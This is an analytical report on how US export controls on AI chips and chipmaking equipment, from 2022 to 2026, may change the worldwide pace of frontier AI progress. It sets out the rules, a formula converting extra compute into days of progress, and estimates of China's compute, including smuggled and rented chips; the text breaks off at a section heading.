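# How chip export controls affect the worldwide pace of frontier AI progress

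## What the export controls restrict and how they could affect AI progress worldwide

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and of the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export rules, has revised these controls several times since, mostly tightening them but loosening them in January 2026. BIS says the controls are needed because the computing that trains a chatbot can also help design weapons and plan military operations. Most of the debate is about how far China's AI systems trail American ones. The controls may also affect how fast the best AI systems anywhere improve, but that is a separate question that requires its own evidence.

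### AI chips and the firms that make them

Training a large AI model, and later running it for users, is mostly a matter of multiplying very large tables of numbers. Each multiplication splits into many small steps that a chip can carry out at the same time. Graphics processing units (GPUs), originally made for drawing video games, suit this work because they do thousands of simple operations at once, while an ordinary processor works quickly through a few streams of instructions. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces how Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, adapted its GPUs to this arithmetic. In 2016 Nvidia added hardware for 16-bit numbers, which take half the memory of 32-bit ones, and in 2017 it added units that multiply whole small tables in a single tick of the chip's clock.

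Compute is the processing capacity used to develop and run AI systems. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, have improved their models largely by using more compute, alongside better algorithms and more data. The compute that large models demand doubles every 6 to 10 months, according to estimates that Del Sozzo and colleagues cite, while the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubles about every 17 months. Developers have to make up the difference by using more chips or running them for longer, so what a developer can attempt depends on how many chips it can get.

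Very few firms can supply advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs its chips but owns no factory, so TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs), manufactures them. The processor is paired with high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips with a very wide connection to the processor. Nearly all of this memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Foundries print the finest circuits with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. AMD and Intel sell competing GPUs, and Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the two companies have narrowed the performance gap, though not enough to threaten Nvidia's position. Both depend largely on the same foundry and memory makers as Nvidia.

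This concentration gives the US government leverage, because it can control the whole trade by regulating a few companies. It also means that Chinese and American customers compete for the same capacity, so TSMC production slots and memory that are not used in chips for China can be used in chips for American customers.

Chips differ so much in speed that simply counting them means little. A common unit is the H100-equivalent, the rated processing power of one Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip. American export law uses total processing performance (TPP), which is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, times the number of bits in each operation (The National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, counting each multiply-and-add step as two, which gives a TPP of 15,832. By TPP, one B200, from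 Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, equals about 2.3 H100s, and one B300 about 3.4. An H200 counts as exactly one H100 despite its larger, faster memory, because neither unit accounts for memory.

### Chip controls and equipment controls

BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), which announced the first of these controls, listed two sets of measures. Chip controls limit the sale of finished AI chips and, more recently, the rental of access to them, which determines who can use the chips that exist. Equipment controls determine how many chips China can make for itself by limiting the sale of the machines and components needed to make advanced chips.

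Chip controls and equipment controls can therefore have different effects on the world's chip supply. When a chip control blocks a sale, somebody else can buy the chip unless the seller cuts production. When an equipment control works, a Chinese factory makes fewer chips, which reduces the world's supply, although the machine may go to a factory in another country and make up some of the loss. Equipment controls also have longer-lasting effects, because a factory that lacks a machine today makes fewer chips for years, whereas a licence can restore chip sales within months.

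In October 2022 BIS drew the line for Chinese factories at three points:

- processors with three-dimensional transistors at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or finer
- working memory with a half-pitch, a measure of how tightly its lines are packed, of 18 nanometres or less
- flash memory with 128 layers or more

Applications to equip a Chinese-owned factory beyond those points face a "presumption of denial", meaning that BIS refuses them unless the applicant gives it a strong reason not to. In September 2023 Huawei nevertheless sold a phone with a processor past the threshold, a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC, China's leading foundry. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), treats the phone as the clearest sign that the rules' designers had underestimated China's ability to get around technical thresholds.

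Much of the chipmaking equipment comes from Japan and the Netherlands, beyond the ordinary reach of American law. The United States restricts it through the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. In December 2024, BIS extended the rule to foreign-made chipmaking equipment that contains any American integrated circuit, and told exporters to presume that all of it does. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* interprets this as covering virtually every such machine in the world. Countries that adopt matching controls can get exemptions, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. The December 2024 package also controlled high-bandwidth memory as a component, so Chinese chip designers could no longer freely import the memory their processors need.

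### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The chip controls of 7 October 2022 restricted a chip only if it combined high processing power with a fast connection to other chips. The connection speed test was a mistake because a seller could slow the connection without reducing processing power, as Nvidia did in versions it made for China, and a buyer could make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

A year later, on 17 October 2023, BIS dropped the connection test. Under the replacement, described in BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), a chip needs a licence if it exceeds either the old performance limit or a new limit on performance density, which is performance relative to the chip's area. The rules also required a licence for sales to any company headquartered in China, even if the buyer is a subsidiary in another country. In May 2026 BIS confirmed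 that this requirement still applied, as the law firm Crowell & Moring reported in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

The doubt arose from the most ambitious rule of the series, which never came into force. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, in its last days. The rule required licensing for advanced chips going anywhere in the world, exempted eighteen allies and partners, set a cap per country for many others, and controlled the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed systems, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule, as described in Kirkland & Ellis'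 *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), so any effect it had on the trade came from firms that acted in anticipation.

Nvidia designed the H20, a slower chip, to stay within the 2023 export limits. On 9 April 2025, US officials told the company that the H20 would also need a licence for export to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments (NVIDIA, 2025).

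The one clear loosening followed within the year. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the United States would allow sales of the H200, and the rule took effect on 15 January 2026. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials judge each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, as does AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of 20,919; the Blackwell chips do not. An exporter must certify, among other things, that:

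- its shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of what it has shipped for use in the United States
- the sale will not delay any order from an American customer for advanced chips
- the chips will not take up foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better ones for American users

If exports reached the ceiling, China would receive one chip for every two that stay in the United States, or a third of the two countries' combined total. The other two conditions address the competition for shared capacity, though a seller may struggle to prove that it meets the last one when one foundry serves everybody. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out that chips from Taiwan would therefore enter the United States first and presumably incur a 25% tariff.

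Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the new policy could cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. This figure compares individual chips. Most of the practical uncertainty is about how many chips a Chinese buyer can obtain, which the figure doesn't include.

Throughout these years Chinese companies could also use the chips remotely by renting them in data centres in other countries. On 16 November 2026 BIS issued an interim final rule against this, which took effect three days later (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Anyone who ships advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States now needs a licence if they know that it gives, or will give, Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. This is equivalent to 758 H100s, or five racks of 72 B200s each, according to the National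 Law Review. Sellers must find out who their customers' customers are, and if a data centre will not tell them, BIS presumes that they knew of such access.

Besides covering renting, the rule requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that chips will be sent on to China. Users headquartered in the US are exempt if they meet monthly reporting requirements. The rule also makes it harder for foreign foundries to manufacture Chinese-designed chips and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, according to The National Law Review (2026).

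These restrictions stop short of a complete ban on renting. BIS will decide applications case by case, and data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule's text does not cover data centres in the United States, because the chips in them have not been exported. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) lists open questions, including the grounds on which BIS will grant licences and what happens to data centres that apply but do not receive one in time. BIS also now interprets its 2023 rule as having forbidden some of this renting all along, which makes the restrictions harder still to date. Many companies had read that rule differently, so the relevant date for estimating effects is when companies changed their behaviour.

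Also in November 2026, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s and the rest of that chip generation to China. The company gave no reason, CBS News reported in *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, and the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain banned. The January rule is still in force, but its main user has stopped using it. On 29 November, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that Washington would tighten the controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times.

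### Five routes to the world frontier

Tao also relays a CNBC report that tighter access to Nvidia's chips, together with other measures, could widen the performance gap between the leading Chinese and American models through 2027. Such a forecast concerns the lag, meaning how far in time one side's best system trails the best in the world. The lag can grow because Chinese laboratories slow down, American ones speed up, or both. If only the Chinese laboratories slow down, the world frontier, meaning the capability of the best AI system anywhere at a given date, need not change.

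The question is whether the controls bring forward or delay the date at which the world's best AI system reaches a given capability, and by how much. People have proposed five ways the controls could change that date.

- Chips that China cannot buy may go to American laboratories instead, which would speed the frontier up, or may go unmade or into the hands of less capable developers, which would slow it if a Chinese laboratory would otherwise have led.
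- American chip designers lose Chinese customers, and with them money for research, so better chips arrive later and the frontier slows.
- China builds its own chip industry sooner and on a larger scale than it otherwise would, which in time adds to the world's compute and speeds the frontier up.
- Chinese laboratories that are short of chips find ways to get more capability from each one, and once they publish their methods everybody's progress speeds up.
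- The contest between the two countries changes how hard the leading laboratories push, which speeds the frontier up if the controls inflame the rivalry and slows it if they leave the Americans with a lead secure enough to take their time.

Opinion on the controls falls into two camps. The first holds that they slow China and leave everyone else alone. Emily Kilcrease, one of the experts quoted by the Washington think tank CNAS (2023), described the rules of October 2023 as meant to slow China's growth in chips, supercomputing and AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* uses the same reasoning to object to the H200 sales, arguing that they give China high-end chips it would not otherwise have, and so the means to build better frontier models. This camp's case rests on a guess about who would have been ahead without the controls. Slowing China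 barely affects the frontier if an American laboratory would build the best system either way, but it slows worldwide progress if a Chinese laboratory would have taken the lead.

The second camp holds that the controls backfire. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warns that the tighter rules before Congress would probably limit innovation in the United States too. BIS has argued both sides. In 2023 it was closing loopholes, but in May 2025, under a new administration, it said the AI Diffusion Rule would have "stifled American innovation". When the H200 rule came out, BIS under secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that controlled sales to China would strengthen the American technology ecosystem (BIS, 2026). Chinese analysts cited by Tao expect tighter controls to limit access to advanced computing. They also expect demand for cheap AI services to speed up the switch to domestic chips.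 The Rhodium Group's *All In* described the October 2023 package as a bet that time and innovation favour the United States even as China hurries to replace American technology.

The word "backfire", however, can describe both outcomes that slow AI progress worldwide and outcomes that speed it up. The controls would backfire and slow progress if they cost Nvidia the money for its next design. They would also backfire, from the US government's point of view, if they gave China a large chip industry that it would not otherwise have built, but this would speed up progress.

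## Choosing the measure, the comparison and the conversion from compute to time

Two people can accept the same facts about the export controls and still disagree about whether they slow AI progress. One may be thinking of Chinese AI and the other of AI worldwide, or one may be comparing today's rules with free trade and the other with slightly weaker rules. An estimate therefore needs a specified outcome and a specified counterfactual, which is the scenario the controls are compared with. Most of the evidence is about chips, so answering a question about dates also requires a way to convert chips into time.

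### Three outcomes that can move apart

A study can measure how controls affect the world frontier, China's best system, or the total amount of AI the world can run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leading American developer has 2 million H100-equivalents, the leading Chinese developer has 500,000 and everyone else has 10 million. The Chinese developer wants to buy 300,000 more. A new rule blocks the sale, the American developer buys 200,000 of the chips instead, and the manufacturer never makes the other 100,000.

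| H100-equivalents | Without the rule | With the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading American developer | 2.0 million | 2.2 million | +10% |
| Leading Chinese developer | 0.8 million | 0.5 million | −37.5% |
| World total | 12.8 million | 12.7 million | −0.8% |

If more compute means better systems, this rule speeds up the world frontier, sets China's best system back a long way and slightly reduces total AI use.

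Now suppose that an advertising company buys the 200,000 chips to decide which videos to show people. China's loss and the world total are the same as before, but the frontier does not move. This scenario is realistic. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Much of the rest runs recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and AI for images or biology. The number of chips in American hands is therefore a poor measure of the number that the leading laboratories use.

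The position of the frontier also depends on which abilities are measured. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score, and in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led it with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, however, Fable led by 167 to 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish the narrow abilities that help to improve AI from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. More compute could advance the narrow abilities faster than the broad ones, so researchers should state which kind their estimates cover.

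### The comparison and the horizon

The most ambitious counterfactual is a world with no controls since 2022. It requires estimating four years of events that never happened, including how many chips Chinese companies would have bought once ChatGPT appeared, nearly two months after the first rules, and how hard Beijing would have pushed its own chip industry anyway. A narrower counterfactual keeps the chip controls but removes the equipment controls, so Chinese factories could buy the machines they wanted while Chinese laboratories still could not buy Nvidia's best chips. This isolates the effect on how many chips the world makes.

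Policy arguments usually make a smaller comparison, between today's rules and looser or tighter ones. For example, *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, defended the decision to license H200 sales partly on the grounds that AI progress had reached a plateau. That premise no longer holds, since the best score on Epoch's index rose by about 12 points between November 2025 and September 2026. The comparison is still useful, but "today's rules" can mean either the rules as written or the trade that takes place under them. The two now differ for the H200, which Nvidia no longer ships to China. Loosening a rule changes little if the seller will not sell or Beijing will not let Chinese companies buy.

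Results do not carry over from one comparison to another. Even if H200 licences would barely move the frontier, four years of controls may have moved it more.

The time horizon matters for the same reason. Within a year, the controls mostly change who gets chips that factories were already going to make. Over five years, they can also change how much Nvidia spends on new designs and how many chips China makes. Over ten years, so much can change that the answer depends largely on assumptions about future AI research. The same controls could speed up frontier progress over one horizon and slow it over another, so a result is incomplete unless it states its horizon.

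### Converting extra compute into days

Suppose that a developer's compute grows by a factor *g* each year, and that its systems improve as its compute grows. A second developer is identical except that it always has a fraction *x* more compute. It reaches any given amount of compute, and so any given capability, earlier by

time shift = ln(1 + x) / ln(g) years

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula measures the extra compute as a share of a year's growth. With 10% more compute and *g* at 2.5, ln(1.1) is 0.095 and ln(2.5) is 0.916. Dividing gives 0.104 years, or about 38 days.

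At that rate, compute doubles in about nine months, so a developer that doubles its compute gains about nine months. In the invented example, the American developer gains 38 days and the Chinese developer loses about six months. The gap between them widens by more than seven months, but the world frontier advances by only 38 days.

The formula assumes that the developer keeps its 10% advantage as its compute grows. The time shift from a single extra batch of chips shrinks instead. If the developer's compute grows 2.5 times a year, a batch that began as 10% of it amounts to 4% after one year, and the time shift falls from 38 days to 16. After two years it is about six days. An estimate that treats a one-off diversion of chips as a permanent percentage change will be several times too large.

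Developers also improve algorithmic efficiency, the capability they get from a given amount of compute. Researchers multiply compute by efficiency to get "effective compute". If compute grows 2.5 times a year and efficiency triples every year regardless of how many chips anyone has, effective compute grows 7.5 times a year. The same 10% increase in compute is then worth ln(1.1) / ln(7.5) years, or about 17 days. The extra chips are as useful as before, but they equal fewer days of progress because progress is faster.

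The 38-day figure applies if efficiency does not improve at all, and also if it improves only as fast as compute allows. The second case is the realistic one, because researchers need chips to test new methods. If efficiency rises in proportion to some power of compute, a developer with 10% more chips also ends up with better methods. The extra progress and the normal yearly progress then grow by the same factor, so dividing one by the other still gives 38 days. The gain takes time to reach the full 38 days, though, because better methods accumulate gradually.

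*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) works out what this view implies for the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. If better methods depend on compute for experiments, growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute, so a slowdown in compute growth slows growth in the time horizon by the same proportion. The paper fits its forecast to data from OpenAI alone.

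*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It compared older and newer model designs trained at a range of sizes and found that the newer design's advantage grew with compute. The newer design needed 6.3 times less compute than the older one in a very small training run and 26 times less in a run 30 times larger. An improvement like this helps a developer little without the chips to exploit it, which favours the 38-day figure. However, the experiments were tiny, and applying the result to frontier models meant extrapolating across a factor of about 100,000. By contrast, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* observed in February 2026 that AI systems had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. This suggests that some efficiency gains do not need more chips, so the answer probably lies between the two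 cases.

### How fast compute and efficiency are growing

The value of 2.5 for *g* comes from Epoch AI, which finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. This rate covers only new chips, and the total stock can grow at a different rate for a while. The world stock about tripled in 2025. In a November 2026 analysis, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports growth of 2.6 times in a year. Growth was 4.6 times by a measure of how well chips run AI agents, which also counts memory and the connections between chips, so the choice of unit also affects the result.

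Individual developers' compute has grown faster than the industry's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute*, the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year.

For the recent past, the frontier developer's own growth is the better choice of *g*, but it cannot stay above the industry's growth for long. If OpenAI and Anthropic began with 20% of the world's compute and grew a third faster than the world, they would hold about 80% of it within five years. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the supply of chips. A figure near 2.5 is therefore more sensible for a five-year estimate, provided the industry's growth does not slow.

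Estimates of efficiency gains vary far more. The figure of 3 times a year comes from a 2024 study of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about 6 times a year. When it tracks only the developers with the best methods at each date, its estimate rises to about 9 times, with a range from 3 to 40. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho gives a best guess of 10 times, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, but calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

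The highest estimates of algorithmic progress are for catching up with existing models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. Followers can save a great deal of compute by training on a stronger model's outputs. The leader has no stronger model to copy, so the 60× figure does not belong in a calculation about the world frontier.

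The table shows how many days 10% more compute is worth under different assumptions.

| Yearly growth in compute | Efficiency depends on compute | Efficiency triples regardless | Efficiency rises tenfold regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (new chips worldwide) | 38 days | 17 days | 11 days |
| 3 times (world stock in 2025) | 32 days | 16 days | 10 days |
| 4 times (OpenAI in 2024 and 2025) | 25 days | 14 days | 9 days |

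Whether efficiency depends on compute changes the answer more than the choice of growth rate does. No entry exceeds six weeks, so a large effect on the frontier would require either a much bigger change in the leader's compute or something that makes an early advantage grow.

### When a head start grows

A developer that is 38 days ahead this year is still 38 days ahead next year if it keeps its 10% advantage and nothing else changes. This is a level effect, a one-off time shift after which progress continues at its old speed. A rate effect is a lasting change in speed, so the number of days gained keeps increasing.

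AI systems that do AI research could produce a rate effect. More chips would run more artificial researchers, who would find better methods, which would make the next generation of artificial researchers more capable. Cunningham and colleagues set out when such a loop sustains itself. It depends on how much a 1% rise in efficiency, with the number of chips and human researchers fixed, increases the amount of further improvement found each month. If the increase is less than 1%, growth slows as efficiency rises and a head start gradually fades, but if it is more than 1%, growth speeds up and a head start grows.

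Compute can affect the speed of research even without a self-sustaining loop. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a model to study agreements to restrain AI. In that model, the pace of progress depends on how good current systems are at research, multiplied by the square root of research compute. Four times the compute doubles the pace, and 10% more raises it by about 5%. If compute then stopped growing, a developer with 10% more would finish a year's worth of progress about 17 days sooner and five years' worth about 85 days sooner.

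In the model, however, compute doubles every six months, which soon far exceeds a 10% advantage. Its equation implies that having 10% more research compute throughout brings forward the top of its capability scale, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, by only about 16 days out of 18 months. Over a longer run the gain could never exceed 25 days, the result of the time-shift formula when *g* is 4. But the first half of the capability scale takes 15 months and the second half only 3, so a 16-day lead means a much larger gap in capability at the end than at the beginning. An estimate that reports only days can miss this difference, while a small time shift can look enormous if only capability is reported.

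### Whether chips or researchers hold back AI research

A self-sustaining loop is plausible if AI research is mainly short of researchers, because AI systems could fill the gap. It is less plausible if research is mainly short of chips for experiments, because the added AI systems would have to wait for the same chips.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to study how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years. A firm that can easily replace one with the other should respond by using far more compute per researcher. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of compute to researchers rises when researchers become 1% more expensive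 relative to compute. If the elasticity is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, a shortage of either holds research back.

The simpler model gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean researchers could largely make up for a lack of chips. The other model counts how many experiments a firm can run near the size of its largest AI models. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages as the AI models grew. This model gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The two models reach opposite conclusions from the same 27 observations because only the second assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the AI models.

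Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two, and their data are rough. Their staff numbers include people who do no research. They also assume that every firm in every year spent a third as much compute on research as on training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. A later estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues is that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The two estimates may use different definitions of research. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu warn that a changing ratio could badly distort the experiment-based result.

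Later work has not settled the matter. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds the evidence mixed. It reports estimates that doubling research effort more than doubles efficiency in three subfields of AI, which favours a self-sustaining loop. It also concludes that a loop driven by software alone is impossible if experiments need proportionately more compute as frontier training runs grow, and nobody knows whether they do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that chips for experiments may be scarce but leaves this out of its model, so its results apply only if chips are not the constraint.

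Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute, or at least ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice as much of each. In a July 2026 report listed by Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell adds another possible limit, which is that even millions of artificial researchers might be unable to divide up their work and combine the results efficiently.

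A shortage of chips makes each chip diverted by the export controls more valuable to an American laboratory now, which supports the larger figures in the table. But it also makes a self-sustaining loop less likely, so the gain would probably remain a level effect.

By late 2026 AI systems were doing a substantial amount of AI research, but they had probably not started such a loop. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. According to Epoch AI, contributors to the code for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, added very demanding pieces of work on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. In one comparison that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time.

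Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop would sustain itself if each additional point on Epoch's index made AI research 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its coding tool in February 2025. Anthropic's staff have estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive, or about 9% more productive per point. The true figure is probably lower because people tend to overestimate such gains.

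The 15% threshold is uncertain. It assumes that efficiency triples each year, but Epoch AI's best guess is a tenfold increase, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the 9% would exceed that. The threshold rises again if a large part of the measured efficiency gain comes from using more compute. For a one-year estimate, a level effect is the safer assumption. A five- or ten-year estimate should give results both with and without a self-sustaining loop, because the evidence cannot rule one out.

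### Why comparing before and after misleads

A simpler method would be to check whether AI progress sped up or slowed down after the controls began. It sped up. The best score on Epoch's index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. Someone who believes the controls sent more chips to American laboratories could cite this as confirmation.

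The dates do not support that conclusion. The first rules came 18 months before the change, and an advocate can always choose a delay that makes the dates fit, or pick the October 2023 rules instead. The date and size of the acceleration also depend on the measure. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that the index accelerated by 90%, while the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, accelerated by 40%, starting in October 2024.

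Other causes fit the timing much better. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds an acceleration in three of four measures, seemingly driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In the same few months, developers began to use more compute to run their models and more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Epoch AI cannot separate the effects of these changes, even though they all directly affect how AI systems work. The effect of the controls is less direct and would be even harder to isolate. ChatGPT's success also set off a worldwide rush to buy chips within months of the first rules, so a comparison of compute before and after October 2022 mostly measures that boom.

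The period before the rules is also a weak baseline. Epoch AI's index goes back only to December 2021, and its values from before 2023 are very uncertain, as Epoch AI warns. The older turning points may also shift, because Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a new statistical method for the index from November 2026.

Even with a perfect baseline, if the controls moved the world frontier by several weeks in either direction, the effect would probably be too small to detect on the index. At 15 points a year, a 38-day shift equals about 1.6 points, whereas Epoch AI's uncertainty range for a single model, GPT-5.2, ran from 149 to 157.

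## Estimating how much compute China lost and whether it would have led

If a Chinese lab would have built the world's best AI system without export controls, then the controls have slowed the world frontier as well as China. Judging this requires knowing how much compute Chinese developers have, how much they would have had, and how close the extra compute would have brought them to the leading American lab. Researchers can count only the first of these, and even those estimates range from about 1 million to 6 million H100-equivalents.

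### Counting China's compute

Chinese developers get compute by buying foreign chips legally, buying chips made in China, obtaining smuggled chips, and renting remote access to chips in other countries. Most datasets cover only some of these sources.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates who owns the world's AI chips, using sales figures, company accounts and analysts' research. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total. Google alone owned roughly a quarter, or about 5 million H100-equivalents, which implies that Chinese companies owned about 1 million. The estimate for China excludes smuggled and rented chips.

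China's share is twice as large in Epoch AI's import data. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The dataset counts chips by the country they are in, whoever owns them, so it does not count chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia as part of China's share. It may include some smuggled chips, because China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

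In April 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, added up all four sources to estimate how much compute Chinese developers can actually use. *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. In a second ChinaTalk article, a colleague working separately started from what Chinese AI services need and also arrived at 2.8 million. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the second estimate depends on an assumed usage rate. The colleague calculated that China needs about 558,000 H100-equivalents in service, then assumed that only 20% of all its chips are working at any moment. The article gives 10% to 30% as the common range for that share, which implies a total of 1.9 million to 5.6 million. A 20% rate also means that four in five chips are idle, in transit or in reserve, which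 is hard to believe of a country short of chips.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published a higher total in October 2026. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on the study, gives 4.6 million H100-equivalents for 2026 and a forecast of 8.8 million for 2027.

| Estimate | China's compute | Smuggled chips | Rented chips |
|---|---|---|---|
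| Epoch AI, by owner, end of 2025 | just over 5% of the world's, or about 1 million | left out | left out |
| Epoch AI, by country, since 2022 | about 10% of the world's | perhaps some | left out |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 2.8 million | counted | counted |
| IFP, October 2026 | 4.6 million | counted | counted |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | about 6 million (implied) | counted | counted |

Chinese companies acquired more chips during 2026, but the figures in the table also rise partly because the estimation methods changed, so the increase is not a growth rate.

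### Smuggled and rented chips

Estimates of chip smuggling have wide ranges because nobody knows how much of the trade goes undetected. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling from each end of the trade. On the export side, it adds up the chips named in indictments and press investigations, a total of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Two alleged cases account for about 90% of these, and many of the allegations have not reached a verdict. The model discounts allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then scales up for undetected cases. Its central assumption is that a quarter of the trade is detected, with a range of 10% to 80%. The resulting estimate is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

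On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the volume each handles, which gives about 700,000. Combining the two estimates gives a median of 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of the AI compute in China at the time. At the top of the range, most of the AI compute in China would have been smuggled.

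Earlier estimates by CNAS and ChinaTalk fall within this range, but they only weakly confirm it because the seller-based half of Epoch AI's model uses CNAS's method, and ChinaTalk projected its 2025 figure from CNAS's 2024 one. Epoch AI finds that smuggling roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents, so older estimates soon become too low.

Remote access is even harder to measure, because cloud companies rarely disclose their customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, probably near the low end. IFP estimated about 1 million in 2026 and expected 2.8 million by the end of 2027. *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, an Economist article reprinted in Mint, cites IFP as finding that remote access supplies nearly a quarter of China's compute and smuggling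 another fifth. ChinaTalk lowered its figure for remote access from more than a third in April to about a fifth in November, after building a new model.

The average understates how much rented chips matter to the best Chinese systems. In ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, rented chips make up a third of the compute in clusters large enough for frontier training, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. That is about as much as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Three data centres in Johor, Malaysia, hold almost all the rented capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants.

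### How much the controls took away

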